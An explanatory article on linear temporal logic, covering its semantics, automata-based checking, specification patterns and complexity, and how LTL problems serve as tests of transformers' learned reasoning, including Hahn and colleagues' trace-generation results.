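# Linear temporal logic as a specification language and testbed for neural networks

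## What linear temporal logic says and how it is checked

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating how a sequence of events must unfold. It adds operators about time to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not", and a formula is true or false of a single sequence. Engineers use it mainly to specify what hardware and software must do, in a form that a program can check. A typical requirement is that an operating system eventually grants every request a user program makes for a resource.

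In LTL this requirement is written G(request → F grant). The words *request* and *grant* stand for atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each step of the sequence. F means "eventually", so F grant is true at a step if a grant comes at that step or later. The arrow means "if ... then", so request → F grant is true at a step if there is no request at that step or if a grant comes then or later. G means "always" and requires request → F grant to be true at the current step and all steps after it. Without the G, the formula would cover only a request at the very start of the sequence.

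The formula allows more than the English may suggest. One grant can answer ten requests, a grant can come a million steps late, and grants can come without any request. A stricter variant is G(request → (request U grant)), where U means "until", which requires the request to stay active until the grant arrives.

The logic began in philosophy, where Arthur Prior lectured on a logic of tenses in 1954, as Vardi recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*. In 1968 Hans Kamp proved that temporal logic with "until" and its past-time counterpart "since" can express exactly what first-order logic can express about points on a discrete time line. (First-order logic refers to the steps directly, as in "for every step x with a request there is a step y, no earlier than x, with a grant".) Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977) brought temporal logic into computer science. The classical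 theory of program correctness dealt with programs that take an input, compute and stop. Pnueli also wanted to cover programs such as operating systems, for which "halting is rather an abnormal situation" and whose correctness depends on how they keep responding. The 1977 version had only "eventually" and "always"; "next" and "until" were added later.

### Grammar and truth conditions

A small core is enough for the whole language. Hahn, Kreber and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks*, build every formula from atomic propositions with ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), X ("next") and U. With p for any atomic proposition, the grammar is:

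φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

A trace records which atomic propositions are true at each step. In the standard form of the logic it never ends. Truth depends on the trace and on a step i, counted from 0:

- p is true at step i if the trace lists p among the true propositions at step i.
- ¬φ is true at step i if φ is false at step i.
- φ ∧ ψ is true at step i if φ and ψ are both true at step i.
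- X φ is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at step i if there is a step k ≥ i at which ψ is true, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including k.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

The clause for U requires ψ to be true eventually, so a trace on which φ is always true but ψ never is does not satisfy φ U ψ. If ψ is true at the first step, φ need never be true.

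The remaining operators are abbreviations. F φ is short for true U φ. Since "true" holds at every step, this requires only that φ hold now or at some later step. G φ is short for ¬F¬φ, meaning that there is no step, now or later, at which φ fails. These operators can be nested. G F p means that p is true infinitely often, because at every step p is true then or later. F G p means that from some step on, p is always true.

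Some formulas use past operators, which refer to earlier steps. Y φ is true if φ was true at the previous step, P φ if φ was true at some earlier step, and φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") if ψ was true at some earlier step and φ has been true at every step after that. "Every message received was sent earlier" is written G(receive → P send). Past operators add nothing to what LTL can express, according to Vardi, but they can make a formula exponentially shorter.

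Definitions of U and S differ on whether they include the present step. The definition of U above includes it, but *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) uses strict versions of U and S, which skip it. The paper then defines the other past operators from S, with P φ as "true S φ" and Y φ as "false S φ". The second definition works because "false" can hold at all the steps in between only if there are none. The paper applies the logic to finite strings and evaluates a formula at the last symbol, looking back. Three conditions then pick out the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on: the last letter is b, every b has an a directly before it, and every a except one at the start of the string has a b directly before it.

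### Lassos and symbolic traces

A computer can store an infinite trace if it is a lasso, a finite prefix followed by a finite cycle that repeats forever. Suppose a request comes at step 0 and a grant at step 1, and the trace then repeats two steps forever, the first with a request and the second with nothing. To evaluate G(request → F grant) on this lasso, one works from the inside out. A table of the subformulas' truth values needs only four columns, one for each step from 0 to 3, because the trace from step 4 onwards is the same as the trace from step 2 onwards.

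| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 (cycle) | Step 3 (cycle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| request | true | false | true | false |
| grant | false | true | false | false |
| F grant | true | true | false | false |
| request → F grant | true | true | false | true |
| G(request → F grant) | false | false | false | false |

F grant is true at steps 0 and 1 because there is a grant at step 1. It is false from step 2 on because the trace then repeats a cycle that contains no grant. The implication therefore fails at step 2, the only step with a request and no grant then or later. G requires the implication to hold at the current step and every later one, so G is false at all four steps, because steps 0 and 1 lead to step 2 and step 3 loops back to it. The lasso therefore does not satisfy the formula. Adding a grant at step 3 would make F grant true in all four columns, along with every row below it.

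Much of a trace is often irrelevant to a formula. X X G a requires a at every step from step 2 on and leaves steps 0 and 1 open, along with every other proposition. Hahn and colleagues therefore work with symbolic traces, in which each step carries a small propositional formula instead of a complete list of what is true. If semicolons separate the steps and braces mark the cycle, the symbolic trace for X X G a is

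true ; true ; {a}

and every ordinary trace that fits this description satisfies the formula.

Even in symbolic form, a formula can have several different solutions. For example, the symbolic trace ¬a ∧ b ; a ; {true} satisfies (b U a) ∧ (a U ¬a), because a is false at step 0, which satisfies a U ¬a immediately, and b is true until a becomes true at step 1, which satisfies b U a. The trace a ; ¬a ; {true} also satisfies the formula, because a is true at step 0, which satisfies b U a immediately, and false at step 1, which satisfies a U ¬a. The two solutions contradict each other at step 0, but a checker has to accept both.

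### Safety and liveness

Requirements on infinite traces differ in how they can be violated. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions now in general use, which treat a property as a set of infinite sequences. A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a sequence that satisfies it. The usual example is mutual exclusion, G ¬(critical₁ ∧ critical₂), which requires that two processes never be in their critical sections (the parts of their code that use a shared resource) at the same time. Once both are inside, nothing later can undo the violation.

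A liveness property is one for which every finite sequence has some continuation that satisfies it. G(request → F grant) is a liveness property because, even after a thousand unanswered requests, a grant at every following step would make the formula true. "Every request is granted within three steps" is instead a safety property, because once three steps have passed after a request without a grant, no continuation can satisfy it.

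Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, φ U ψ combines the safety property that φ does not fail before ψ holds with the liveness property that ψ eventually holds. Alpern and Schneider used topology to prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property A, let B be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L contain every sequence that is in A or outside B. The intersection of B and L is exactly A. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be continued to a sequence in L. If the beginning has a continuation in A, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all of its continuations lie outside B and so are in L.

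### When the sequence ends

Plans and business processes end, so researchers in both areas often apply LTL to finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, observed that the AI literature had paid little attention to what changes when traces are finite. The grammar stays the same, but X φ now also requires that a next step exists, and φ U ψ requires ψ to hold by the last step.

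At the last step of a finite trace, X φ is false for every φ, even the constant true. So ¬X p is true there and X ¬p is false. The two formulas are equivalent on infinite traces, but on finite traces, moving a negation across an X changes the requirement.

On a finite trace, F φ requires φ to hold by the last step. For example, the complete trace request, grant, request violates G(request → F grant) because the last request gets no answer. If the same three steps are only the beginning of an infinite trace, they don't yet violate the formula, since a grant could still follow. This difference matters for any program that monitors a run still in progress. De Giacomo and Vardi also consider "liveness" a poor name for F φ on finite traces, because a finite trace can refute it.

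Some formulas lose their intended meaning on finite traces. If a light blinks forever, G F on is true of the infinite trace and F G on is false. On a finite trace, both mean only that the light is on at the last step, because that step has no future except itself. G(request → F grant) still has a sensible meaning, which is that every request is granted, at the same step or later, before the trace ends.

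Tools for infinite traces can also handle finite ones. De Giacomo and Vardi add a proposition, Tail, that is true while the finite trace lasts and false forever after. They translate X φ into X(Tail ∧ φ) and φ U ψ into φ U (Tail ∧ ψ), translating φ and ψ in the same way. On finite traces, LTL can define exactly the star-free languages, which exclude some simple sets, such as the set of all traces of even length.

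### From formula to automaton

Most tools check formulas by turning them into Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton has finitely many states and changes state as it reads a trace one step at a time. It accepts an infinite trace if some run on that trace visits an accepting state infinitely often.

Two states, "clear" and "waiting", are enough for G(request → F grant). The machine starts in "clear", the accepting state, and moves to "waiting" when a request comes without a grant in the same step. It returns to "clear" at the next grant. On the lasso in the table above, it moves to "waiting" at step 0, back to "clear" at step 1, and to "waiting" at step 2, where it stays forever. It rejects the trace because it visits "clear" only finitely often. If there were a grant at step 3, it would return to "clear" on every round of the cycle and accept the trace.

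The general construction uses the fact that φ U ψ is true now exactly if ψ is true now, or φ is true now and φ U ψ is true at the next step. Applying this equivalence throughout a formula gives conditions on the current step and obligations for the next one. The automaton's states are sets of obligations, the conditions label its transitions, and its accepting states rule out runs that postpone some ψ forever. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula because there can be exponentially many such sets.

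To find a satisfying trace, the program treats the machine as a graph and searches for a path from the initial state to an accepting state and a cycle from that state back to itself. The labels along the path form the prefix of a lasso, and the labels along the cycle form its repeating part. In the two-state machine, the loop at "clear" gives the shortest satisfying trace, the symbolic trace {¬request ∨ grant}, where ∨ means "or". If no such path and cycle exist, the formula has no satisfying trace. Hahn and colleagues generated their reference solutions with this kind of search.

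Model checking uses an algorithm to decide whether every possible run of a system satisfies a formula. It uses the same search, but with the formula negated. The negation of the request formula is F(request ∧ G ¬grant), which means that at some point a request comes and no grant comes then or later. The program builds an automaton for this negation and combines it with a model of the system, so that the combination accepts exactly the system's runs that violate the original formula. If there are none, the system satisfies the formula. If the search finds one, it is a lasso that shows the developer how the system can fail.

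A model checker may find a proof or a counterexample, but it may also run out of time or memory because the system has too many states (Krsmanovic, Ghanem and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Representations Through Contrastive Neural Model Checking*). Model checking is nonetheless used well beyond universities, and LTL is the basis of two standard hardware specification languages, PSL (Property Specification Language) and SystemVerilog Assertions.

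### Specification patterns

All of this assumes that someone has written the right formula, which is harder than the request example suggests. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, gives the example of a rule that an elevator may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the doors opening there. The LTL version contains five U operators, each nested inside the one before.

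Their remedy is a catalogue of specification patterns, which are reusable templates for recurring requirements. The table shows five of them with their LTL translations from the project's website, Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*. The translations use W, "weak until", which is like U except that the second condition need never hold, so φ W ψ means (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

| Pattern | Meaning | Formula |
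|---|---|---|
| Absence | p never happens | G ¬p |
| Existence | p happens at some point | F p |
| Universality | p is always true | G p |
| Precedence | p does not happen before s has | ¬p W s |
| Response | s follows whenever p happens | G(p → F s) |

Every pattern also has a scope, which sets where in the run it applies: the whole run, the part before some event, the part after it, or one of two kinds of interval between events. Limiting the scope quickly complicates the formula. The absence of p over the whole run is G ¬p, but its absence before an event r is F r → (¬p U r), which is true by default if r never happens.

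Dwyer and colleagues checked whether their catalogue matched practice by collecting 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, which included published verification papers, other researchers and students on a verification course. They did the matching themselves and found that 92% of the specifications were instances of their patterns. This is good evidence about what users of verification tools were writing in the 1990s, but weaker evidence about what people in general would want to specify.

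Researchers have since also used the catalogue as a source of test material. Its eleven templates, each in five scopes, give 55 formulas. Hahn and colleagues joined random selections from 55 such patterns with "and" to make training problems for a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer turns each symbol of a sequence into a list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of layers. For each position, its attention mechanism scores how relevant the other positions are and feeds information from the high-scoring ones into that position's list.

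## Why the logic suits tests of learned reasoning

A neural network that answers a question correctly may have reasoned its way to the answer, seen the question in training, or picked up an unintended clue from the way the test-makers produce their questions. To tell these cases apart, testers need a supply of fresh problems, answers they can be certain of, and control over the difficulty. They also benefit from a quick way to check any proposed answer, since a problem may have correct answers that nobody wrote down in advance. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, set similar aims for tests of reasoning about time, and add that a test should check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

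It is easy to generate new LTL problems and check their answers with certainty. A program can write formulas at random or assemble them from patterns, and the truth conditions determine exactly whether a trace satisfies a formula. In 24 hours on 20 processors, Hahn and colleagues generated 1,664,487 pairs, each containing a formula assembled from patterns and a trace that satisfies it.

### Finding a trace and checking one

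The usual way to check a finite trace is to start at its last step and work backwards (Kuhtz and Finkbeiner, 2012, *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds*). Each subformula needs a small, fixed amount of work per step, because the values it depends on are already known. Checking a formula with 100 subformulas on a trace of 50 steps takes 5,000 of these updates. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner proved that the work also divides well among parallel processors. A lasso takes little more work, because two backward passes over the cycle are enough.

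Finding a satisfying trace is much harder than checking one. With six propositions there are 2³⁰⁰ traces of 50 steps. Solvers don't have to search through all of them, but every known method takes exponential time on some formulas. One reason is that the solutions can be very long. A fairly short formula can describe a 20-bit binary counter that goes up by one at every step, and no lasso with fewer than 1,048,576 steps satisfies it. Checking that lasso takes little time relative to its own length, but a lot relative to the length of the formula.

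Symbolic traces can also be hard to check. The symbolic trace {true} stands for every possible trace, so checking it against a formula means deciding whether every trace satisfies the formula, which is as hard as finding a satisfying trace. A tester can instead fill in the open propositions in any way the symbolic trace allows and check the single trace that results. If this check succeeds, it shows that the formula has a solution, but not that the whole symbolic trace is correct.

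### The tasks and their complexity

Researchers have trained or tested networks on five main tasks.

| Task | Given | Asked | How to check the answer | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace checking | A formula and a lasso | Is the formula true of the lasso? | Compute the truth values | Polynomial time |
| Satisfiability | A formula | A satisfying trace, or "none exists" | Evaluate the formula on the trace; "none exists" needs a solver | PSPACE-complete |
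| Model checking | A formula and a system | Does every run satisfy the formula? If not, which run fails? | Confirm that the system allows the run and that the run violates the formula; "yes" needs a model checker | PSPACE-complete |
| Reactive synthesis | A formula about inputs and outputs | A system that satisfies it whatever the inputs, or "none exists" | Model-check the system; "none exists" needs a solver | 2EXPTIME-complete |
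| Learning a formula | Positive and negative example traces, and a size limit | A formula within the limit that is true of the positive traces and false of the negative ones | Evaluate the formula on every trace and measure its size | NP-complete |

The last column describes the worst case. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. 2EXPTIME allows a running time of 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the input's size or a polynomial in it. For n = 10, that is a number with 309 digits. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class, meaning that a fast method for solving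 it would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

*The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL* (2008) traces the two PSPACE results to Sistla and Clarke. The running time of model checking grows exponentially with the size of the formula but only linearly with the size of the system. *Deep Learning for Temporal Logics*, by Schmitt, Hahn and colleagues, gives the complexity class for synthesis. In *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024) proved that learning a formula within a size limit is NP-complete. The limit makes the problem hard, because without it a long formula that describes each positive trace would be enough.

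Some of these tasks also have a yes-or-no form. *Teaching LTLf Satisfiability Checking to Neural Networks* (2022) covers networks that decide whether a formula has a satisfying finite trace, and *OCTAL* (2022) applies graph neural networks to model checking. A yes-or-no answer includes no evidence that it is correct, and random guessing is right half the time on a balanced test set. Producing a trace is harder, and general language models can attempt it without special training. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) includes a prompt for this task that explains the operators and lasso notation and gives four solved examples.

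### Two right answers to one formula

Like the earlier example (b U a) ∧ (a U ¬a), the formula (a U b) ∧ (a U ¬b) has contradictory solutions. It is one of a few handwritten formulas on which Hahn and colleagues also tried their models. Its two targets, b and ¬b, can come in either order, with a true until the second:

a ∧ ¬b ; b ; {true}

a ∧ b ; ¬b ; {true}

If the solver's reference answer is the trace that starts with a ∧ ¬b, exact-match accuracy counts the other trace as an error, although it satisfies the formula. It also counts ¬b ; b ; {true} as an error, which is correct because that answer allows a to be false at step 0, and then a U b fails. Semantic accuracy accepts the other trace and rejects only ¬b ; b ; {true}.

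Hahn and colleagues' best model reached 69.1% exact-match and 96.8% semantic accuracy on pattern formulas, so more than a quarter of its answers were correct traces that differed from the solver's. If the network had only learned to imitate the solver, most of the answers that differed would probably be wrong. The gap therefore suggests that it learned something about what makes a trace satisfy a formula. This evidence is weaker if the formulas are easy to satisfy. For example, F p is true of any trace in which p holds at least once, and a network could satisfy many such formulas without much understanding. A useful baseline would be how often a trace written for one formula in the test set also satisfies another.

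### Controls on difficulty

The simplest way to control difficulty is to change the size of the formula. Joining many small formulas with "and" also resembles real use, since engineers need to know whether a long list of requirements is consistent. *SAT-based Explicit LTL Reasoning* (2015) names such long conjunctions as the reason satisfiability is often hard in practice. According to Hahn and colleagues, classical tools start to reach their limits when a formula joins more than eight patterns. But a long formula can still be trivial, such as one that joins G p for each of a hundred different propositions p.

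Testers can also vary the number of propositions and the nesting depth, which is how many temporal operators sit inside one another. Each extra proposition doubles the number of possible steps. Limiting the propositions alone does not make the problem easy. *On complexity of propositional Linear-time Temporal Logic with finitely many variables* (2017) proves that satisfiability and model checking remain PSPACE-hard with a single proposition. *The Complexity of Generalized Satisfiability for Linear Temporal Logic* (2008) cites earlier work in which combined restrictions on the operators, their nesting and the number of propositions made the problem NP-complete or easier.

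Overlapping "until" conditions are a more direct source of difficulty. The two-condition example above extends to four:

(a U (b ∧ c)) ∧ (a U (b ∧ ¬c)) ∧ (a U (¬b ∧ c)) ∧ (a U (¬b ∧ ¬c))

No two of the four targets can be true at the same step, so the trace must reach them at four different steps and keep a true until the last. There are 24 possible orders, and exact-match scoring would count only one as correct. Most of the models that Hahn and colleagues trained solved the version with two conditions, but none solved this one. One model's answer was a ∧ b ∧ c ; a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c ; b ∧ c ; {true}, which reaches b ∧ c twice and never guarantees either case in which exactly one of b and c is true.

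The tester can also control the length of the trace, directly in trace checking and through the formula in trace generation, where, for example, a chain of X operators can place a condition many steps ahead. In *LTLBench*, Tang and Belle (2024) varied the number of events and the number of operators in problems built from random graphs, and used a model checker to find the answers. The six language models they tested struggled with the complex problems, though those models are now old.

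### Other testbeds

Propositional satisfiability, the problem of finding truth values that make an ordinary "and/or/not" formula true, has an even simpler checker and a well-understood way to control difficulty. Random formulas built from clauses of a fixed length are almost always satisfiable when the ratio of clauses to variables is low and unsatisfiable when it is high. The hard problems lie in between, as *New Models for Generating Hard Random Boolean Formulas and Disjunctive Logic Programs* (2018) explains. But propositional logic has no notion of time. Each variable gets one value, whereas an LTL solution has to account for values that change and conditions still waiting to be met. Hahn and colleagues used propositional formulas as a comparison and again found a large gap between exact-match accuracy (58.1%) and semantic accuracy (96.5%). This makes it less likely that the gap in LTL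 was a quirk of one solver.

Tests that present temporal reasoning problems as stories do involve time, but their results depend on the wording. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) reviews several text-based tests. In StepGame, which tests reasoning about the relative positions of objects, errors in the templates that turned the facts into English made the original results hard to interpret, and many questions labelled as ten-step problems needed fewer steps. In Test of Time, which tests temporal reasoning, the order of the facts affected the models' accuracy.

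Generating stories from formal rules removes part of this problem. Zhou and colleagues use Allen's interval algebra, a system of 13 relations between two stretches of time, such as "before" and "overlaps". Their difficulty score combines the number of events with the kinds of relation, and it had a correlation of about −0.96 with the accuracy of eight reasoning models. They also checked the models' reasoning steps and found that mid-sized models reached the right answer through invalid reasoning about 28% of the time. A satisfying trace for a demanding LTL formula is harder to guess than one of 13 relations, and the trace itself proves that the formula can be satisfied. But people seldom describe time in formulas, so success in LTL is weak evidence that a model can follow an ordinary account of events.

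### Objections and replies

Automatically generated problems may be mostly easy. In Hahn and colleagues' random set, fewer than 0.05% of the formulas had a solution trace larger than 62, so almost none required the very long traces that LTL permits. Established collections have the same weakness. *LTLf satisfiability checking* (2014) reports that a single quick technique settled 5,879 of 7,448 benchmark formulas interpreted over finite traces.

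Random systems can be uninformative in another way. *Towards realistic large random models of labeled transition systems* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2026) studies a random model of large systems, with parameters based on how engineers compose real systems. For any fixed LTL formula, the probability that such a system satisfies it tends to either 0 or 1 as the system grows. A network could then score well on model checking by learning one answer per formula and ignoring the system. If the system has only one initial state, the probability still converges, but its limit can lie between 0 and 1, which gives testers some room to avoid the problem. More generally, testers can keep the formulas that are hard for solvers and report accuracy by difficulty instead of as one average.

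The solver that produces the answers also affects which formulas enter the training set. When Hahn and colleagues assembled their pattern formulas, the program stopped adding patterns in about 37% of cases because the solver had needed more than a second. Formulas that are hard for that solver are therefore missing from the data. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves a related result about programs that generate instances of a yes-or-no problem, with their answers, in polynomial time. If the problem is NP-hard, such a program must miss some instances, and the instances it does produce form an easier problem. The proof relies on the standard assumption that NP differs from coNP (the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs).

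The proof uses the fact that anyone who knows the generator's random choices can rerun it and confirm the answer. Every generated instance therefore has a short proof of its answer, whether that is "yes" or "no". NP-hard problems in general should not have short proofs for both answers.

Yehuda and colleagues also showed the effect in an experiment. They trained a neural network to decide whether the results of one database query always lie within the results of another. To make the data, they labelled a small set of examples with a theorem prover, then produced 99 more from each by altering it in ways that preserved the label. The network reached 94.2% accuracy on new examples made in this way, but did worse on two test sets that a solver had labelled directly, because it had learned a feature of how the examples were generated.

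LTL satisfiability is NP-hard too, so the theorem covers yes-or-no tests built with fast generators. Yehuda and colleagues point out that it does not cover training without labels, and fast trace checking helps with such training. In *Learning to Check LTL Satisfiability and to Generate Traces*, Luo, Liang and colleagues (2024) built a trace checker out of neural network operations, so that the network can learn from whether its trace satisfies the formula instead of how closely the trace resembles a solver's. They report up to 41.68% better semantic accuracy than earlier neural methods.

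Checking a trace takes little compute, but it does not rule out shortcuts, since a network can learn rules that produce correct traces only for the kind of formula it has seen. When Hahn and colleagues trained a model on random formulas and tested it on pattern formulas of similar size, its semantic accuracy was 24.7%. Training on pattern formulas and testing on random ones gave 38.5%. Almost none of the answers matched the solver's, which they take as a sign that the models had learned the meaning of the logic and not how the solver picks its answers. That may be true of the correct answers, but most were wrong, so much of what the models had learned applied to only one family of formulas. Testing on a second family, built differently, should be standard.

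Finally, classical solvers already do these tasks, and they are still improving. *SAT Meets Tableaux for Linear Temporal Logic Satisfiability* (Geatti, Gigante and colleagues, 2024) presents a recent one called BLACK. This is an advantage for a test, because the solver supplies answers that are certain. Whether networks are also useful as solvers is a separate question. *A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL* (2016) cites a comparison in which no classical method was best everywhere. Luo, Liang and colleagues measured average speedups of 186 and 3,541 times for their network over two established tools on large datasets, but the network is only approximately right, while the tools are exact. *ITG* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches by having ChatGPT propose traces and a checker test them over several rounds, which raised accuracy by 9.7% to 23.4% relative to the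 best earlier method. A checker can confirm that a trace satisfies a formula, but only a solver can establish that no such trace exists.

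## Training a transformer to produce a satisfying trace

Until 2020, researchers who applied neural networks to logic mostly used them for small tasks inside classical tools, such as guiding a solver's search or suggesting one step of a proof. Hahn and colleagues instead trained a transformer to produce a satisfying trace from a whole LTL formula by itself. In *Generating and Solving Temporal Logic Problems with Adversarial Transformers*, Kreber (2022) calls this the first application of deep learning to LTL.

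### The data and the model

The training answers came from Spot, a classical tool that finds a satisfying trace using a Büchi automaton. The details of Spot's algorithm determine which satisfying trace it returns.

The main dataset, LTLPattern126, contains the formulas assembled from specification patterns, with propositions from a supply of six. The program stopped adding patterns to a formula for one of four reasons:

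- The formula had grown beyond size 126, counting every operator and proposition (41% of cases).
- Another pattern would have made more than eight (21%).
- Spot had needed more than a second to find a trace (37%).
- Another pattern would have made the formula unsatisfiable (1%).

Training used 80% of the roughly 1.66 million pairs of formula and trace, and validation and testing used 10% each. A second dataset, LTLRandom35, has a million random formulas of size up to 35 with five propositions. The third, LTLUnsolved254, is only for testing and contains 5,704 pattern formulas of size up to 254 for which Spot found no trace within 60 seconds.

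The transformer reads and writes strings in Polish notation, which puts each operator before its arguments and so needs no brackets. The formula (a U b) ∧ (a U ¬b) becomes `&UabUa!b`, where `&` applies to the two complete expressions that follow it, `Uab` and `Ua!b`. The trace a ∧ ¬b ; b ; {true} becomes `&a!b;b;{1}`.

The model's encoder processes the formula, and its decoder writes the trace one symbol at a time. At each step, the decoder computes a probability for every possible next symbol, based on the formula and the symbols already written. Training raises the probability of the symbol that comes next in Spot's trace. The trained model uses a beam search, which keeps the three most promising partial traces at each step rather than just one. *Names Don't Matter* still sets up the task symbol by symbol.

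The best models had eight layers with eight attention heads each, and training took up to 50 hours on a single graphics processor. Of the settings Hahn and colleagues varied, the number of layers had the largest effect. On random formulas, semantic accuracy rose from 97.1% with three layers to 98.5% with eight. Adding more layers did not help, and a ten-layer model reached 97.6%.

### Results

The table gives the main results. LTLRandom126 is an extra set of random formulas that matches the pattern formulas in size and vocabulary.

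| Trained on | Tested on | Exact-match accuracy | Semantic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTLPattern126 | New formulas from LTLPattern126 | 69.1% | 96.8% |
| LTLPattern126 | LTLUnsolved254 | No reference answers | 83% |
| LTLRandom35 | New formulas from LTLRandom35 | 83.8% | 98.5% |
| LTLRandom35 | Random formulas of size 35 to 50 | 67.6% | 92.2% |
| LTLRandom126 | LTLPattern126 | 1.0% | 24.7% |
| LTLPattern126 | LTLRandom126 | 0.5% | 38.5% |

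The test set of longer random formulas contained 20,000, according to the study's code release, reactive-systems' *DeepLTL*. The 92.2% accuracy depends on a positional encoding that follows the formula's tree structure. Accuracy fell significantly with the standard encoding, which numbers the symbols from left to right.

On LTLUnsolved254, a set of formulas that Spot had failed to solve in 60 seconds, the network was right on 83% and took 15 seconds per formula on average, on a single processor. Hahn and colleagues say that this does not show transformers to be better than classical algorithms in general. Spot builds an automaton that represents every satisfying trace before it looks for one, so a timeout may only mean that the automaton was large. A solver that looks for a single trace might have found many of the missing answers quickly. Kreber points out that Spot's main purpose is not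 satisfiability checking and warns against using its running time as a measure of difficulty. In one dataset from Kreber's thesis, Spot needed 3.4 milliseconds on average for unsatisfiable formulas and 46.2 for satisfiable ones, although the unsatisfiable ones were generally longer.

### How much of the semantics the model learned

*Transformers Generalize to the Semantics of Logics*, an earlier version of the same paper by Hahn, Schmitt and colleagues, concluded that networks can learn the semantics of LTL, apparently more easily than the solver's peculiarities. The gap between exact-match and semantic accuracy supports this, provided that satisfying the test formulas requires some understanding of them.

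Many pattern formulas can be satisfied by a simple trace. One example from LTLPattern126 combines three requirements: whenever a is true, d must be true at the same step or later; f may be true in at most two separate stretches; and after the first c, b may be true in at most two separate stretches. Spot's solution repeats a single step forever, with c and f false and either a false or d true. The second requirement holds because f is never true, and the third because c is never true.

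Kreber found this to be typical. Most patterns with a limited scope hold by default if the event that opens the scope never occurs, so a trace can often satisfy large parts of the formula by leaving those events out. In a dataset generated in nearly the same way as LTLPattern126, Spot's traces had 1.91 steps on average. Kreber's rule of thumb is that a trace needs at least three steps to be interesting as a temporal problem.

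Kreber then built a harder dataset by replacing single propositions in the patterns with small random formulas and adding conditions that forced some of the events to happen. The average trace grew to 3.67 steps. A model with the same architecture, trained and tested on the satisfiable formulas in this dataset, did much worse. It produced many incorrect traces across a wide range of formula sizes, and more malformed ones as the formulas grew.

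The same thing happened in propositional logic when Hahn and colleagues tested a harder set of formulas. The generator added clauses to each formula until one more would have made it unsatisfiable, which tends to leave few solutions. On this set, semantic accuracy was 65.1% and exact-match accuracy was 56.6%. The gap was 8.5 points, compared with 38.4 on ordinary random formulas, where semantic accuracy was 96.5%. The gap probably shrank because there were fewer alternative solutions to find, so a large gap partly reflects how many solutions the formulas have.

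The tests with swapped datasets are even harder to reconcile with the strong claim, since the operators mean the same in random formulas as in patterns. The model trained on random formulas solved 45 of the 55 individual patterns, but only 24.7% of the formulas that join several of them. Some of this drop is expected, because a model with an independent 82% chance of solving each of eight patterns would solve all eight only about 20% of the time. The low score may therefore come from moderate errors that add up rather than from a complete failure to understand the patterns.

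The model trained on pattern formulas transferred less well. It solved 40 of the 80 formulas in three other published collections, while the model trained on random formulas solved 69. This seems odd, because engineers' requirements resemble patterns more than they resemble random formulas. One possible reason is that the pattern data are all built from only 55 basic shapes. Another is that most training formulas were long combinations, while these test formulas were not combined.

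The models seem to have learned rules that respect the meaning of the operators on formulas like those in training but only partly carry over to others. This goes beyond imitating Spot, but the models have not fully learned the semantics, since they lose most of their accuracy on different kinds of formulas in the same logic.

### Four overlapping demands

The handwritten formula with four overlapping "until" conditions shows what such a failure looks like:

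(a U (b ∧ c)) ∧ (a U (b ∧ ¬c)) ∧ (a U (¬b ∧ c)) ∧ (a U (¬b ∧ ¬c))

A model trained on LTLRandom35 answered

a ∧ b ∧ c ; a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c ; b ∧ c ; {true}

Step 0 reaches the target b ∧ c, and step 1 reaches ¬b ∧ ¬c, with the proposition a true beforehand. Two targets remain, b ∧ ¬c and ¬b ∧ c, but step 2 returns to b ∧ c, and from step 3 on the trace does not constrain any proposition.

A symbolic trace satisfies a formula only if every ordinary trace it stands for does. *Learning to Estimate System Specifications in Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) gives the example of a symbolic trace that leaves b open at the third step, which violates X X b because b might be false there. One way of filling the gaps that violates the formula is therefore enough to refute the model's answer. If b and c are both true at every step from step 2 on, then none of those steps has exactly one of them true, and two of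 the four demands fail.

The gaps can also be filled in a way that satisfies the whole formula, by making a true at steps 2 and 3, b ∧ ¬c true at step 3, and ¬b ∧ c true at step 4. The model's answer is therefore incomplete, but it doesn't contradict the formula. A lenient checker that looked for any suitable way to fill the gaps would accept it.

A correct answer gives each target its own step:

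a ∧ b ∧ c ; a ∧ ¬b ∧ c ; a ∧ b ∧ ¬c ; ¬b ∧ ¬c ; {true}

| Target | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| b ∧ c | Step 0 | Step 0 |
| ¬b ∧ c | Not guaranteed | Step 1 |
| b ∧ ¬c | Not guaranteed | Step 2 |
| ¬b ∧ ¬c | Step 1 | Step 3 |

The proposition a is true at steps 0, 1 and 2, so it holds at every step before each target. It can be true or false at step 3 because U no longer requires it to hold.

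To write this answer, a model must track which targets it has already met. The handwritten formulas are too few to show how common such failures are, but they show that a model can fail this way even when its average accuracy is high.

### Networks that answer yes or no

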